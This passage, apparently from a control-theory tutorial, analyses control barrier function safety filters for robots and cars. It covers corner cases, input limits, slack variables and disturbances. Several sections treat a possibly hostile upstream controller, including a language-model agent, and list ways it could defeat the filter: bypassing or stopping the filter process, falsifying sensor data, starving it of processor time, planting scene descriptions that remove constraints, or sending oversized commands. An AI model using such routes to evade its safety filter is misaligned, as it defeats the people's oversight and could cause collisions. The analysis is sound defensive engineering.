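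The averaging argument covers one smooth h, and it can fail at corners. Suppose two walls meet at a right angle, the robot's distances from them are x₁ and x₂, and a programmer saves computing time by enforcing only the constraint for the nearer wall. The robot starts one metre from both walls, and the opponent commands 10 m/s towards both. When wall 1 is slightly nearer, the filter limits the robot's speed towards wall 1 to 2x₁ but lets it approach wall 2 at 10 m/s. Wall 2 then becomes the nearer one, and the filter limits only the approach to wall 2. The filter switches so rapidly that the robot's average speed towards each wall is 5 + x, where x is the common distance, and the robot passes through the corner after about 0.18 seconds.

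Alyaseen and co-authors show that controllers of this type are generally unsafe when the dynamics are discontinuous and the safe set has corners. Coker and Cui avoid the problem by enforcing every barrier whose value is within a fixed tolerance of the smallest one. Both constraints are then active near the diagonal, so neither distance can become negative.

### A solution that leaves although the edge condition holds

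Filippov's definition restores the existence of solutions but does not make them unique. In the corridor, a robot that starts exactly at the centre can go left, go right or stay under the opponent's command. All three motions are safe, but without uniqueness, checking only the edge of C is no longer enough to guarantee safety.

Return to the robot in front of a single wall, with x' = u, h = x and the safe set x ≥ 0. This time the upstream controller commands u_nom = x^(1/3), the cube root of the distance, which is negative when x is negative. In C the command never points towards the wall, so the filter u = max(u_nom, −2x) passes it through, and the closed loop is

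x' = x^(1/3)

At the edge, h' = 0, as the boundary condition requires, and the gradient of h is 1. One solution from x = 0 stays there forever. Another is

x(t) = −(2t/3)^(3/2)

The function x(t) = −(2t/3)^(3/2) satisfies the equation x′ = x^(1/3) because its derivative and its cube root are both −(2t/3)^(1/2). It starts in C and is 54 centimetres behind the wall after one second. Mestres and colleagues cite this equation as one with infinitely many solutions from the origin, since the state can also stay at zero for any length of time before moving away.

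In the example by Konda and colleagues with h = x³, the barrier function caused the failure because its gradient vanished at the boundary. Here the command causes the failure, because the cube root is infinitely steep at zero and the closed loop is therefore not Lipschitz there. In practice, if a programmer switched the filter off outside C, a robot that noise had pushed a micrometre past the boundary would escape along almost the same path.

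Enforcing the barrier condition outside C as well as inside it prevents this escape. For negative x, the filter replaces the negative command x^(1/3) with the positive bound −2x. The robot's velocity then points back towards C, so the escaping curve no longer satisfies the equation. Several solutions from zero remain, because the state can still stay at zero for a time before moving away from the wall, but all of them stay in C. Enforcing the condition on a slightly larger set therefore ensures safety without the uniqueness that the textbook theorem relies on.

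*Sufficient conditions for forward invariance and contractivity in hybrid inclusions* (2019) uses a similar square-root example to show that when solutions are not unique, the invariance of a set depends on how the system behaves outside it. For continuous motion, its main theorem therefore imposes a condition only on states just outside the set's boundary.

A trajectory can also leave the safe set without an eccentric upstream controller. Mestres and co-authors use Stephen Robinson's quadratic program with four inputs, whose constraints vary smoothly with the state and can all be strictly satisfied at every state. The fourth component of its solution is continuous but becomes arbitrarily steep near the origin. They use this component as the vertical velocity of a point that moves right at speed 1/2. From the origin, the point can follow either the horizontal axis or the parabola with height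 t²/8. If the safe set C is everything on or below the axis, the edge condition holds, but the point can still leave along the parabola. Imposing a barrier condition on an open set containing C again prevents this.

None of these results ensures that a solution lasts forever. Jimenez Cortes and colleagues name two assumptions that rule out finite escape from inside the set: a compact safe set and linear growth, meaning that the speed never exceeds a constant plus a multiple of the state's size. The unbounded command u_nom = x², which earlier sent the robot infinitely far from the wall within a second, violates the linear growth assumption.

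### Random commands

The bound for the coin-tossing controller held for every sequence of tosses, and the same argument covers any random upstream controller. Once the outcome of every draw in a run is fixed, the command is an ordinary function of time, and the theorem shows that h stays nonnegative. This holds for every possible outcome, so the robot never leaves C, and the probability of leaving is zero under any distribution.

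Randomly drawn commands can depend on one another, and their distribution can be unknown and change over time. The argument requires only that each sample path of the command is measurable and that the closed loop has a solution. A controller that draws a new command at each update meets the first requirement because its output is piecewise constant.

An upstream controller might draw a velocity once a second from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1 m/s. Without the filter, a robot that starts one metre from the wall hits it within the first second if the draw is −1 m/s or lower, which happens about 16% of the time. With the filter, the probability of hitting the wall is zero, even though the controller can draw arbitrarily large velocities.

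Testing gives weaker assurance. If a robot completes 1,000 independent runs without a collision, its collision probability is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, but only for commands drawn from the same distribution as those in the test.

Coker and Cui apply the path-by-path argument inside a planner. Their method extends model predictive path integral control, which simulates many randomly perturbed command sequences and gives more weight to those that score better on the planner's objective. The standard version uses much of its computation on simulated trajectories that crash. Coker and Cui filter each sampled command during simulation. If the computer integrates the motion exactly, every simulated trajectory that starts in the safe set stays there, whatever the random perturbations.

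The argument covers only randomness that passes through the filter, not random forces on the robot itself, which change its motion after the filter has chosen the input.

### Commands that depend on a hidden state

Many upstream controllers have memory. A pilot remembers the last warning light, and a language model's context contains earlier messages, descriptions of camera images and its own previous answers. The robot can therefore receive different commands at different times even when its position and speed are the same, so u_nom is not a function of x.

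To include the memory, write z for everything the upstream controller stores, and let u_nom = π(x, z) for some rule π. The pair (x, z) is the state of a larger system. Since h depends only on x, its rate of change along the larger system is still

h' = L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u

The barrier condition and K(x) do not depend on how z evolves, so they stay the same even if z is a hundred thousand words of text that no engineer has read. A malicious instruction planted in the model's context may change the commands completely, but it does not change the lower bound on h.

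The piecewise argument is enough to show that the trajectory exists, because a language model issues commands at separate moments and u_nom is constant between them.

### The filter as a player in a game

One can describe a hostile upstream controller as the filter's opponent in a game. Before play starts, the designer gives the opponent h, α, the robot model and the filter's source code. At every instant, the opponent observes the full state and its history and chooses u_nom, and the filter responds with u. The opponent tries to minimize the lowest value h ever reaches, and wins if that value is negative.

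Games of this type are usually hard to solve, because a player can accept a disadvantage now to gain more later. The standard method requires solving a partial differential equation over the whole state space, which quickly becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows. The barrier condition provides a bound without this calculation. Whatever the opponent has done so far, the fastest rate at which it can make h fall at the current state is

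min over u in K(x) of [L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u] ≥ −α(h(x))

The bound on the right depends only on the present value of h. A feint or a detour can change h, but the same bound applies at the new value, so by the comparison lemma h never becomes negative. In the wall example, the constant command of −10 m/s already made h fall as fast as the bound allows, so an opponent with perfect knowledge of the filter could not have brought the robot any closer. Choosing a strategy at random does not help the opponent either, because every resulting path obeys the bound.

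The filter has the advantage because it chooses its input after the opponent has committed to a command. If the opponent could alter the input after the filter had checked it, the inequality would no longer be guaranteed to hold for the input the motors receive. Computer security experts call this weakness a time-of-check to time-of-use vulnerability.

### An opponent with other ways to act

The guarantee holds against every opponent that acts only through u_nom. The proof allows any command as u_nom but assumes that the state measurement, the model, h, α and the path from the filter to the motors stay fixed. It does not cover an opponent that can change any of these. The robot in front of the wall, with the filter u = max(u_nom, −2x) and a starting distance of one metre, shows how small a change can break the guarantee.

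The most direct way for an upstream controller to cause a crash is to bypass the filter. If it can also write to the motor controller, it can send −10 m/s straight to it, and the robot crashes after a tenth of a second. The same happens if a language-model agent with access to the robot's files stops the filter process. The filter therefore has to be the only route to the motors and run where the upstream controller cannot edit its code or constants.

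An opponent can also falsify the sensor data. Suppose it adds one metre to every distance measurement. The filter then permits an approach at 2(x + 1) m/s. At that speed, the true distance is x(t) = 2e^(−2t) − 1, and the robot hits the wall after 0.35 seconds. Each input the filter selects satisfies the barrier condition at the measured distance but not at the true one. A hostile upstream controller can falsify the data in this way whenever it maintains the map or runs the perception software on which the filter relies.

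An upstream program can also cause a collision by delaying the filter, without sending it false data. At one metre from the wall, the filter permits 2 m/s. If the upstream program occupies the shared processor for half a second and the motors continue with the last input, the robot reaches the wall before the filter runs again.

The opponent may also control part of the environment. If an upstream controller commands two vehicles and only one has a filter, it can drive the unfiltered vehicle into the filtered one. Let the wall in the example approach at 0.5 m/s, so that x' = u − 0.5. A filter that treats the wall as fixed allows contact after 0.8 seconds. A designer who knows the wall's speed can correct this as Garg and colleagues do, by letting h depend on time and adding ∂h/∂t to the barrier condition, which here gives u ≥ 0.5 − 2x. If an obstacle chooses its own motion, the condition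 must hold for every motion it might choose. Their tutorial includes CBFs designed for adversarial agents among several robots, and describes non-cooperative agents as a relatively little-explored area.

### When a language model writes the constraint

The last channel is the constraint itself. Engineers have a good reason to open it, because many household rules depend on what an object is as well as its shape, and nobody can list all such rules in advance. For example, a robot arm may carry a dry sponge over a laptop but not a cup of water.

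*Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to supply the safety constraints. The system builds a three-dimensional map from colour and depth images and labels each object in it. For each object, it queries the language model with a description of the scene and the names of that object and the object in the gripper. The commands come from a human operator or a learned policy. The system converts them to velocities for the arm's seven joints and passes these through a CBF filter.

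The model's answers shape the filter in three ways. First, the model selects unsafe spatial relationships from a list of 12, such as "above" for a cup of water and a laptop. For each one, the software fits a smooth closed surface around the object's measured points. To represent "above", it first copies the points upwards until they are outside the robot's workspace. The function h is positive when the gripper is outside the surface. Second, the model labels each object "caution" or "no caution", which changes α and therefore how fast the gripper may approach the surface. Third, its output determines whether the gripper may rotate freely.

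For a given set of answers from the language model, the argument about hostile commands also applies to the operator and the learned policy. Neither can move the cup over the laptop if the map is accurate, the program is feasible and the start is safe. The effect of a mistake by the language model depends on which answer is wrong. If it wrongly labels the laptop "no caution", the arm approaches faster, but in the ideal continuous-time model the safe set is unchanged and remains invariant. If it fails to name "above", the region over the laptop becomes part of the safe set. The filter then lets the cup pass over the keyboard, although the theorem still holds for the set the filter enforces.

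Commands and constraints can also come from the same source. Brunke and colleagues let a user write the scene description that goes into the query. If the same person operates the arm, a misleading description can remove a constraint that no joystick movement could overcome. A system in which one language model both plans the motion and writes the constraints would have this problem by design. Du and Chan suggest a similar system, in which a supervising model adjusts both goals and constraint sets.

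Each time the constraint changes, the guarantee again requires the system to start inside the safe set. An arm that picks up a cup while it is already above the laptop starts outside the new safe set.

In *From Words to Safety* (2025), a language model turns free-form instructions into configuration files based on predefined constraint templates, and a sampling-based filter enforces the constraints during navigation. The templates prevent the model from producing a constraint that the filter cannot interpret, but the model can still fill in the wrong object or too small a distance.

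A stricter arrangement would let the model add constraints but never remove or loosen those the engineers have fixed. The system by Brunke and co-authors could support this, since it derives its collision constraints from geometry and uses the language model only for the semantic ones. The model could then never enlarge the safe set beyond what the engineers approved. It could still add so many constraints, or such contradictory ones, that no admissible input satisfied them all.

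## Input limits and whether a safe input always exists

The filter's guarantee does not hold at any state where K(x) is empty. A CBF has no such states, but a function h that is positive in safe states is not necessarily a CBF. Engineers still have to show that the real motors and brakes can satisfy the barrier condition at every state in the safe set.

Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, argues that robotics papers often don't check whether a safe input always exists, and calls h a candidate CBF until someone has checked. In the flawed argument Kim describes, researchers state the theorem for a general system and choose h from geometry, such as the squared distance to an obstacle minus the square of a safety radius. They then put h into a quadratic program and declare the robot safe. But the theorem assumes that a safe input always exists, so they have shown only that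 the robot is safe if that assumption holds.

The problem often doesn't appear in experiments because they use robots that respond to velocity commands. Such a robot can stop at once, so zero speed is a safe input near any stationary obstacle. This is why K(x) was never empty for the velocity-controlled robot in front of the wall. Kim calls these systems passively safe and points out that simple geometric limits would protect them too. Success with them is therefore not evidence about machines with inertia.

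### Relative degree and high-order CBFs

Suppose a car at distance d from a wall drives towards it at speed v. The upstream controller commands an acceleration a towards the wall, and the engine and brakes limit a to between −5 and 5 m/s². The model is d' = −v and v' = a.

If the designer chooses h = d, then h' = −v, which does not contain the input. The barrier condition, −v ≥ −α(d), is then true for every acceleration or for none, so the quadratic program cannot enforce it by changing the acceleration. Hobbs and colleagues note that this happens even if the available acceleration is unlimited. The relative degree of h is the number of times one has to differentiate it before the input appears, which is two here because the car's acceleration first appears in the second derivative.

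High-order CBFs deal with this by applying the barrier condition repeatedly. In the definition Garg and colleagues use, the designer forms a new function from h and its rate of change,

ψ = h' + α₁(h)

and imposes the barrier condition on ψ instead:

ψ' ≥ −α₂(ψ)

If ψ starts nonnegative, it stays nonnegative by the comparison lemma. Then h' ≥ −α₁(h), so h stays nonnegative too, by the same lemma. The system now has to start with both h ≥ 0 and ψ ≥ 0.

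For the car, let both gains be 2 per second, so that α₁(h) = 2h and α₂(ψ) = 2ψ. Then ψ = 2d − v and ψ' = −2v − a. The condition −2v − a ≥ −2(2d − v) simplifies to

a ≤ −4v + 4d

The car must also start with v ≤ 2d. Nothing in this derivation used the fact that the brakes cannot exceed 5 m/s².

### A car that starts braking too late

The car starts from rest 100 m from the wall, and the upstream controller commands full throttle. At speed v, its distance from the wall is d = 100 − v²/10. The filter does nothing as long as −4v + 4d is at least 5, which holds until the car is about 28 m from the wall and travelling at about 27 m/s. At that speed, it needs v²/10, or about 72 m, to stop.

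The filter reduces the throttle and then brakes, but less than a tenth of a second later the condition requires more than 5 m/s² of deceleration, so K(x) is empty. If the software applies full brakes, the car hits the wall at about 21.5 m/s. If it passes on the throttle command, the impact speed is about 31 m/s. If the filter's program left out the actuator limits, it would always find a solution, but the brakes could not deliver it. With the brakes at their limit and the wall 10 m away, the formula requires a deceleration of about 55 m/s².

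The upstream controller decides whether any of this happens. Suppose a cautious planner never lets the speed exceed 2.5 m/s. In every state with v ≤ 2d,

−4v + 4d ≥ −4v + 2v = −2v ≥ −5

so the brakes can always satisfy the condition. The car could drive for years with this planner and never reach a state where K(x) is empty. If somebody then installed a faster planner, the same filter would let the car hit the wall. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Not an Accident*, found that ordinary task requests could lead humanoid robots into states their safety filters could not handle.

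Kim suggests claiming safety only for a limited set of states, for example by bounding the speed. But the claim is independent of the planner only if the filter enforces the bound. The designer could add h₂ = 2.5 − v, which has relative degree one and gives the condition a ≤ 2(2.5 − v). Both constraints are upper limits on acceleration, and full braking satisfies both. The car is then safe under any planner if it starts at a permitted speed, but it can never exceed 2.5 m/s, even when the wall is a kilometre away.

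Lowering the gains is another possible fix. If both are 0.2 per second, the permitted speed is v ≤ 0.2d, and the brakes are strong enough as long as the car stays within 125 m of the wall. But the car is then limited to 2 m/s at a distance of 10 m, although it could stop in time from 10 m/s. Kim describes the same trade-off for the choice of α in general.

Changing α does not always help. *On the Degree of Safety* (2026) separates failures caused by the choice of h or α from failures caused by the set itself. The set of all states with d ≥ 0 causes the second kind of failure because it includes cars that are touching the wall at speed. No continuously differentiable function describing that set can be a CBF, whatever the α. The system d' = −d + u, with |u| ≤ 0.1 and h = d, shows the first kind. At d = 1, h falls at a rate of at least 0.9, so no input can satisfy h' ≥ −0.5h. But d cannot become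 negative if u = 0, and choosing α(h) = h makes the program feasible. The proof therefore fails when K(x) is empty, but a collision does not necessarily follow.

### Putting the stopping distance into h

The function introduced earlier, which subtracts the stopping distance from d, avoids this fault. With brakes of 5 m/s² and no half-metre margin, it is

h = d − v²/10 for v ≥ 0, and h = d for v < 0

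With α(h) = 2h, the barrier condition while the car approaches the wall is

a ≤ 5(2h/v − 1)

The right-hand side is never below −5 when h ≥ 0, so full braking is always in K(x). When the car is stationary or reversing away from the wall, h cannot decrease, and every acceleration is also in K(x). Hobbs and colleagues use the same function, in different units, to show that the program always has a solution.

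If the vehicle starts from rest with 100 m to go and the planner demands full throttle, the filter now intervenes at 20 m/s, when 60 m remain and the vehicle needs 40 m to stop. Over the next two seconds, the filter gradually changes the input from full throttle to nearly full braking. The planner cannot make h negative, even if it always demands full throttle, switches at random or was designed with knowledge of the filter's code.

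The proof needs an added rule because the barrier condition cannot hold on an open region around C. Just outside the safe set, where h is slightly negative, the condition requires more than full braking. The filter therefore applies full brakes whenever h < 0. While the car is still approaching, full braking makes h' = −v − (v/5)a equal to zero, so h cannot fall from zero to a negative value. But full braking cannot raise h again either if something else has pushed the car out of the set.

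The high-order construction can produce the same set if the designer replaces the linear function 2h with α₁(h) = √(10h). The new function, ψ = √(10d) − v, is nonnegative exactly when the car can still stop. The earlier filter failed because, at large distances, 2h permits speeds too high for the brakes to stop the car in time.

### Safe sets for more complicated machines

A set is control invariant if some admissible controller can keep the system in it. The largest such set within the constraints, called the viability kernel, contains every state from which the machine can satisfy them forever. For the car, it is the set defined by h = d − v²/10, but few machines have a formula this simple.

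Engineers can compute the kernel with Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which works backwards from the forbidden states to find all states from which no admissible input avoids them. The amount of computation grows as quickly as it does for an exact solution of the filter's game. On a grid with 100 points per variable, the car needs 10,000 points, a simplified aircraft model with eight variables needs 10¹⁶, and a quadrotor with 13 needs 10²⁶. For systems described by polynomials, engineers can instead use sum-of-squares programming, which proves that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. It can produce smaller safe sets within the kernel.

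Garg and colleagues propose input-constrained CBFs, which generalise high-order CBFs. *Braking within Barriers* (Gacsi, Kiss and Molnar, 2025) describes this approach as shrinking the safe set to account for the input limits. The designer still has to prove that the actuators are strong enough everywhere in the smaller set.

In the backup set method, the designer supplies a backup controller and a small backup set instead of specifying a large safe set in advance. Once the system is in the backup set, the backup controller keeps it there. For example, the controller might brake to a standstill, and the set might contain all stationary states at a permitted distance from the wall. A drone could hover instead of braking, and a fixed-wing aircraft could circle. At every update, the filter simulates the backup controller for T seconds from the current state. The state counts as safe if the simulated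 trajectory obeys all the constraints and ends in the backup set.

These states form a set S, which Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe with a single function. Let φ(t, x) be the state the backup controller reaches from x after t seconds, and let h_b be nonnegative in the backup set. Then S contains the states where

h_I(x) = min{ h_b(φ(T, x)), min over t from 0 to T of h(φ(t, x)) }

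is at least zero. If the backup controller starts in S, the system stays within the constraints for T seconds, ends in the backup set and remains there. S is therefore control invariant, and the backup controller is itself the proof that a safe input exists.

For the car, the smallest distance on the braking trajectory is d − v²/10, so simulation gives the same h as the formula without a derivation. The horizon T must be long enough for the car to stop. Four seconds is enough for speeds up to 20 m/s, and faster states are excluded from S even if the wall is far away.

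All of this depends on a valid backup controller. Gacsi and colleagues list three requirements: the backup set must lie within the constraints, the controller must respect the input limits everywhere, and it must keep the system in the backup set. They say that earlier papers mostly relied on physical intuition and did not always verify the last requirement. Their method starts with a stable linear system, calculates an invariant ellipsoid for it, and shrinks the ellipsoid until the controller never reaches its input limits inside it.

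The method is applied to a car braking while its left and right wheels are on surfaces with different grip. Full braking on both sides stops the car quickly but can make it spin, so the filter keeps its rotation and sideways slip within bounds. The method requires an operating point at which the brakes are not at their limits, and in this application it also assumes that the driver changes the steering angle slowly. The guarantee therefore depends partly on the driver, because the filter controls the brakes but not the steering.

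Hobbs and colleagues describe a version that does not require a trustworthy backup controller. The software stores the last simulated trajectory that passed every check. If the backup controller later fails to find a new one that passes, the machine follows the stored trajectory into the backup set. A neural network can therefore propose the trajectories, because the software checks each one in simulation before the machine relies on it.

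### Blending the command with a backup manoeuvre

A filter that uses S in a quadratic program needs the gradient of h_I, and therefore has to calculate how a small change in the present state alters the whole simulated trajectory. Singletary, Swann and colleagues (2022), in *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones*, found this too slow for the 10-gram computer on a racing drone. They instead mixed the pilot's command with the backup controller's. The same kind of filter later flew on a modified F-16. In the notation of the F-16 paper, the filtered input is

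u = (1 − λ)u_nom + λk_b(x), with λ = e^(−β max(0, h_I(x)))

where k_b is the backup controller and β sets how close to the edge it takes over. Deep inside S, λ is nearly zero and the nominal command passes almost unchanged. At the edge, λ = 1 and only the backup controller acts.

The theorem about this filter assumes a valid backup set and controller, with h, h_b and k_b locally Lipschitz. It also assumes that the nominal command lies in U, is locally Lipschitz in the state and is piecewise continuous in time. Under these conditions, the filtered input has the same continuity properties as the nominal command, and the system never leaves S.

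We can prove by contradiction that S is invariant. If the state left S, λ would equal 1 from that moment, so the system would be following the backup controller from a point in S. But the backup controller never takes the state out of S from such a point. The Lipschitz condition on the nominal command ensures that a unique solution exists, but this argument does not use it. If a language model sends a new acceleration every few seconds, its command meets both regularity conditions because it is constant between updates.

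Keeping u_nom in U is easy. Hobbs and colleagues recommend clamping, which sets any command outside the limits to the nearest limit. If each actuator has its own upper and lower limit, any weighted average of two admissible inputs is also admissible, so the actuators can deliver exactly what the filter computes.

Without clamping, a large command can outweigh the backup controller until h_I is very small. With β = 0.1 per metre and a command of 5 m/s², the car stops accelerating when h_I falls to 6.9 m, then brakes harder and harder. If the planner instead sends 50 m/s² and only the engine limits the result, the car receives full throttle until h_I is 2 m and keeps accelerating until h_I is 0.95 m. The ideal car would still stay in S, but with much less room for error.

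With blending, the function h need not have relative degree one or even be differentiable, so the designer can combine several constraints by taking their minimum. In a simulated pendulum, Singletary and colleagues (2022) found that the blended filter was ten times faster to evaluate than the quadratic program. The quadratic program also began to oscillate near the edge when they raised the gains.

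However, the blended filter also changes safe commands, because λ depends only on the state. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s with h_I = 6.9 m, and the driver brakes at 3 m/s². The quadratic program with α(h) = 2h would leave this command unchanged, but the blended filter increases the braking to 4 m/s². Near the edge, the operator has little control even over motion parallel to it.

### Constraints that conflict

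With a single barrier constraint and separate limits on each actuator, it is easy to check whether a safe input exists at a given state. The engineer sets every actuator to whichever limit raises h most. If that input still violates the barrier condition, K(x) is empty. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2026) combines a similar test with an exact calculation of the closest safe input. As the required correction grows, the actuators reach their limits one after another and none has to leave its limit again, so the algorithm ends after a known number of steps. It also handles limits on how fast an actuator can move, which matter for aircraft control surfaces.

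A feasibility test at the current state cannot detect that the next state will be infeasible. With several constraints, each may be satisfiable alone even though no input satisfies all of them. Suppose the car has to brake at 4 m/s² or more to avoid the wall, which its brakes can do, but a lorry close behind will hit it if it brakes at more than 3 m/s².

In *On the Feasibility and Continuity of Feedback Controllers*, Isaly, Ghanbarpour and colleagues (2024) define a CBF with several components as one for which some input satisfies every constraint at once. They criticise the paper on strong invariance by Usevitch, Garg and Panagou because its definition does not require this. They argue that engineers should verify the property before deployment, for all of the infinitely many states in the set. Their test uses sum-of-squares programming, so it needs polynomial constraints.

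Exact tests exist for some simpler cases. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) gives one for a linear system that has to stay outside an ellipsoid, but the test handles only one such constraint and assumes unlimited inputs. Passing it for each of several ellipsoids does not establish that the constraints are compatible.

If the software passes on the upstream controller's unmodified command when the optimization program has no solution, as in Agarwal's robot arm experiment, the upstream controller has full control exactly when the filter has failed. Full braking or a backup manoeuvre would make the fallback independent of the upstream controller, but neither would restore the safety guarantee.

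### What slack variables cost

Many programmers avoid infeasibility by adding a slack variable δ ≥ 0, which lets the program violate the barrier condition at a price. For the velocity-controlled robot with x' = u, h = x and α(h) = 2h, a typical version is

minimise (u − u_nom)² + 100δ², subject to u ≥ −2x − δ

This program always has a solution, but *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) points out that the solution may be unsafe. The robot did not need the slack because it could always stop.

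At the wall, where x = 0, the original filter never permits a negative velocity. With the slack variable and a command of −10 m/s, the program minimises (10 − δ)² + 100δ². The minimum is at δ = 10/101, so the robot moves through the boundary at about 0.1 m/s. If the upstream controller sends −1000 m/s, the robot crosses at 9.9 m/s. The nominal command still appears only in the objective, but the slack variable has moved part of the safety requirement there too, so a large enough command can outweigh it.

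If the command stays at −10 m/s, the robot comes to rest 5 cm beyond the line, and at −1000 m/s it comes to rest 5 m beyond. In general, the distance is M/(2p), where M is the size of the command and p is the penalty weight. A larger weight reduces the violation, but an upstream controller that can send any number can always offset this by sending a larger command. Clipping every command to ±10 m/s before it enters the program limits the violation to 5 cm for all upstream controllers, and the designer can then move the line 5 cm away from the real wall.

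A penalty proportional to δ instead of δ² can remove the violation completely. At the wall, the program minimises (M − δ)² + pδ, and the solution is δ = 0 when p ≥ 2M. A weight of p = 100 prevents the violation for commands up to 50 m/s but not for larger ones, so this version also needs clipping.

Slack does not compromise safety if it relaxes a constraint other than the barrier condition. Garg and colleagues put one slack variable on the requirement to make progress towards a goal, so the robot may arrive late but remains safe. In another of their programs, the barrier condition is h' ≥ −δh, in the sign convention used here, and δ is a decision variable. This slack has no effect at h = 0, so h still may not decrease there. Isaly and colleagues object to relaxing the condition only inside the safe set because the machine can then approach the edge at high speed and need a violent correction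 there. If the actuators are too weak for that correction, K(x) is empty at the edge.

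## Model error, disturbances and state measurement

The invariance proof assumes that the true h' satisfies the barrier condition, but the filter enforces the condition only on the h' it predicts from its model and the measured state.

Alan, Molnar and colleagues (2023), in *Parameterized Barrier Functions to Guarantee Safety under Uncertainty*, write the true dynamics as

x' = f(x) + g(x)u + Δf + Δg u

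where Δf and Δg are whatever the model leaves out. By the chain rule,

h' = [L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u] + ∇h(x)·Δf + ∇h(x)·Δg u

The filter's constraint applies only to the part in brackets. The term with Δf is an additive error, such as the effect of wind or a slope. The term with Δg is a multiplicative error, which grows with the input, as when a motor delivers less torque than commanded.

The filter corrects an unsafe command before it reaches the motors, but a gust of wind acts on the machine after the filter has chosen the motor input. The designer therefore has to include a safety margin for the gust in advance, which requires a bound on its strength.

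### Setting aside a margin

Take the robot at distance x from a wall again, with h = x and α(h) = 2h, and add a disturbance d of at most 0.2 m/s in either direction, so that x' = u + d. The plain filter enforces u ≥ −2x, which now ensures only that

x' ≥ −2x − 0.2

The right-hand side equals −2(x + 0.1), so x + 0.1 falls no faster than twice its own value per second and never becomes negative. The robot can therefore be at most 10 cm behind the line. Even if the upstream controller always sends zero, a steady disturbance towards the wall can make the robot drift across the line and come to rest about 10 cm behind it, where the filter's outward command of 0.2 m/s balances the disturbance.

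Control theorists call this property input-to-state safety, meaning that a bounded disturbance leads to a bounded violation. In general, if the disturbance can lower h' by at most δ, a trajectory that starts in C never goes below the value of h at which α(h) = −δ, as long as the filter keeps enforcing the barrier condition outside C. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues proved an early version in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2015), and also showed that C itself remains invariant if the disturbance is small enough and shrinks to zero at the edge. For example, if the robot's motors run 20% faster than commanded, the filter's limit of −2x becomes −2.4x, which is still zero at the wall.

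To avoid any violation, the designer subtracts the worst-case effect of the disturbance from the predicted h'. If p is the largest possible size of Δf, the worst case is a disturbance that points straight against the gradient of h, and the robust condition is

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u − ‖∇h(x)‖p ≥ −α(h(x))

For the robot, this condition is u ≥ −2x + 0.2. Adding the disturbance gives x' ≥ −2x again, so the robot never crosses the line, whatever the upstream controller and the disturbance do. However, the robot cannot come closer to the line than 10 cm when there is no disturbance, or 20 cm when the disturbance pushes it away from the wall. The motors must also be able to back the robot away at 0.2 m/s. A function h that was a CBF for the undisturbed system can therefore stop being one once the designer includes the margin.

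An error in the assumed disturbance bound changes the guaranteed minimum distance in proportion. If the true disturbance is 0.2 m/s, a robot with a margin of 0.1 m/s can intrude by 5 cm, while one with a margin of 0.4 m/s stays at least 10 cm away if it starts at least that far away. Alan and colleagues derive this relationship for general systems and illustrate it with a simulated pendulum subject to an unknown force of up to 2 newtons. The pendulum left the safe set when the filter assumed half the true bound, and stayed in a smaller part of the set than necessary when the filter assumed twice the true bound.

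Without a margin, a very small disturbance can break invariance. Maghenem, Ghanbarpour and Saoud (2022), in *Sufficient Conditions for Robust Safety in Differential Inclusions Using Barrier Functions*, therefore call a system robustly safe only if it tolerates some positive velocity error at every state. The robot with the plain filter is safe but not robustly safe, because a hostile controller can hold it arbitrarily close to the wall, where a disturbance of one millimetre per second can push it across. It would cross by only half a millimetre, which shows why the bound on the violation is often more useful in practice than knowing whether invariance holds.

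### A truck that braked too late

Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*, tested a CBF filter under disturbance on a heavy truck, a full-size tractor without a trailer. The filter modified the truck's acceleration command. The function h was the gap to the vehicle ahead minus a required gap that depended on both vehicles' speeds. The team fed the truck's computer a recording of a lead vehicle braking hard so that the runs would be comparable.

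The filter worked in simulation, but on the real truck h consistently became negative. The truck's engine and brakes responded late, so the actual acceleration differed from the commanded one by up to about 4 m/s². The researchers treated the difference as a disturbance, assumed a bound of δ = 4.5 m/s², and added a term to the barrier condition:

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u ≥ −α(h) + ‖L_g h(x)‖²/ε(h)

To see what this term achieves, write a for ‖L_g h(x)‖. The disturbance lowers h' by at most aδ, and the new term raises the required h' by a²/ε. The difference a²/ε − aδ is smallest at a = εδ/2, where it equals −εδ²/4. Therefore, whatever the value of a,

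h' ≥ −α(h) − εδ²/4

With a constant ε and α(h) = γh, h never falls below −εδ²/(4γ). A smaller ε gives a better guarantee but makes the truck follow at a greater distance. The researchers therefore also tried an ε that shrinks as h does, which adds most of the margin when the truck is close to the vehicle ahead.

The tests covered nine settings with three runs each. In five settings h stayed nonnegative throughout, and in all nine it stayed above the theoretical bound. The bounds were weak, however. With constant ε they ranged from −40 to −253 metres, which is useless on a road. The best bound with a varying ε was −3.8 metres, and since the required gap at standstill is 2 metres, even this does not rule out a collision. The most cautious setting kept h above 22 metres, but the truck followed at about twice the intended distance of 25 metres. The tests are good evidence that the added term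 helps in hard braking, but most of the safety they show goes beyond what the theorem guarantees.

The bound of 4.5 m/s² also came from runs with particular commands. If a command jumps from 3 m/s² of acceleration to 5 m/s² of braking and the truck responds late, its actual acceleration at first differs from the command by 8 m/s². The measured bound may be too small for an upstream controller that causes larger jumps than those runs included.

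### Errors that grow with the command

The upstream controller's influence on the error is easiest to see with a robot that can move in two directions. Let x₁ be its distance from the wall, u₁ its commanded speed away from the wall and u₂ its commanded speed along it. The filter's model is x₁' = u₁, but the robot's heading sensor is wrong by about three degrees, so that part of any sideways motion becomes motion towards or away from the wall:

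x₁' = u₁ + 0.05u₂

According to the model, u₂ has no effect on h = x₁. The filter enforces u₁ ≥ −2x₁ and passes u₂ through unchanged. The true dynamics then ensure only

x₁' ≥ −2x₁ − 0.05|u₂|

This is the earlier inequality with 0.05|u₂| in place of 0.2. A sideways command of 1 m/s allows an intrusion of 0.025 m, and one of 10 m/s allows 0.25 m. If u₂ is unbounded, so is the intrusion. An upstream controller can thus push the robot through the wall with a command that is harmless under the filter's model, even though the filter satisfies its constraint at every instant.

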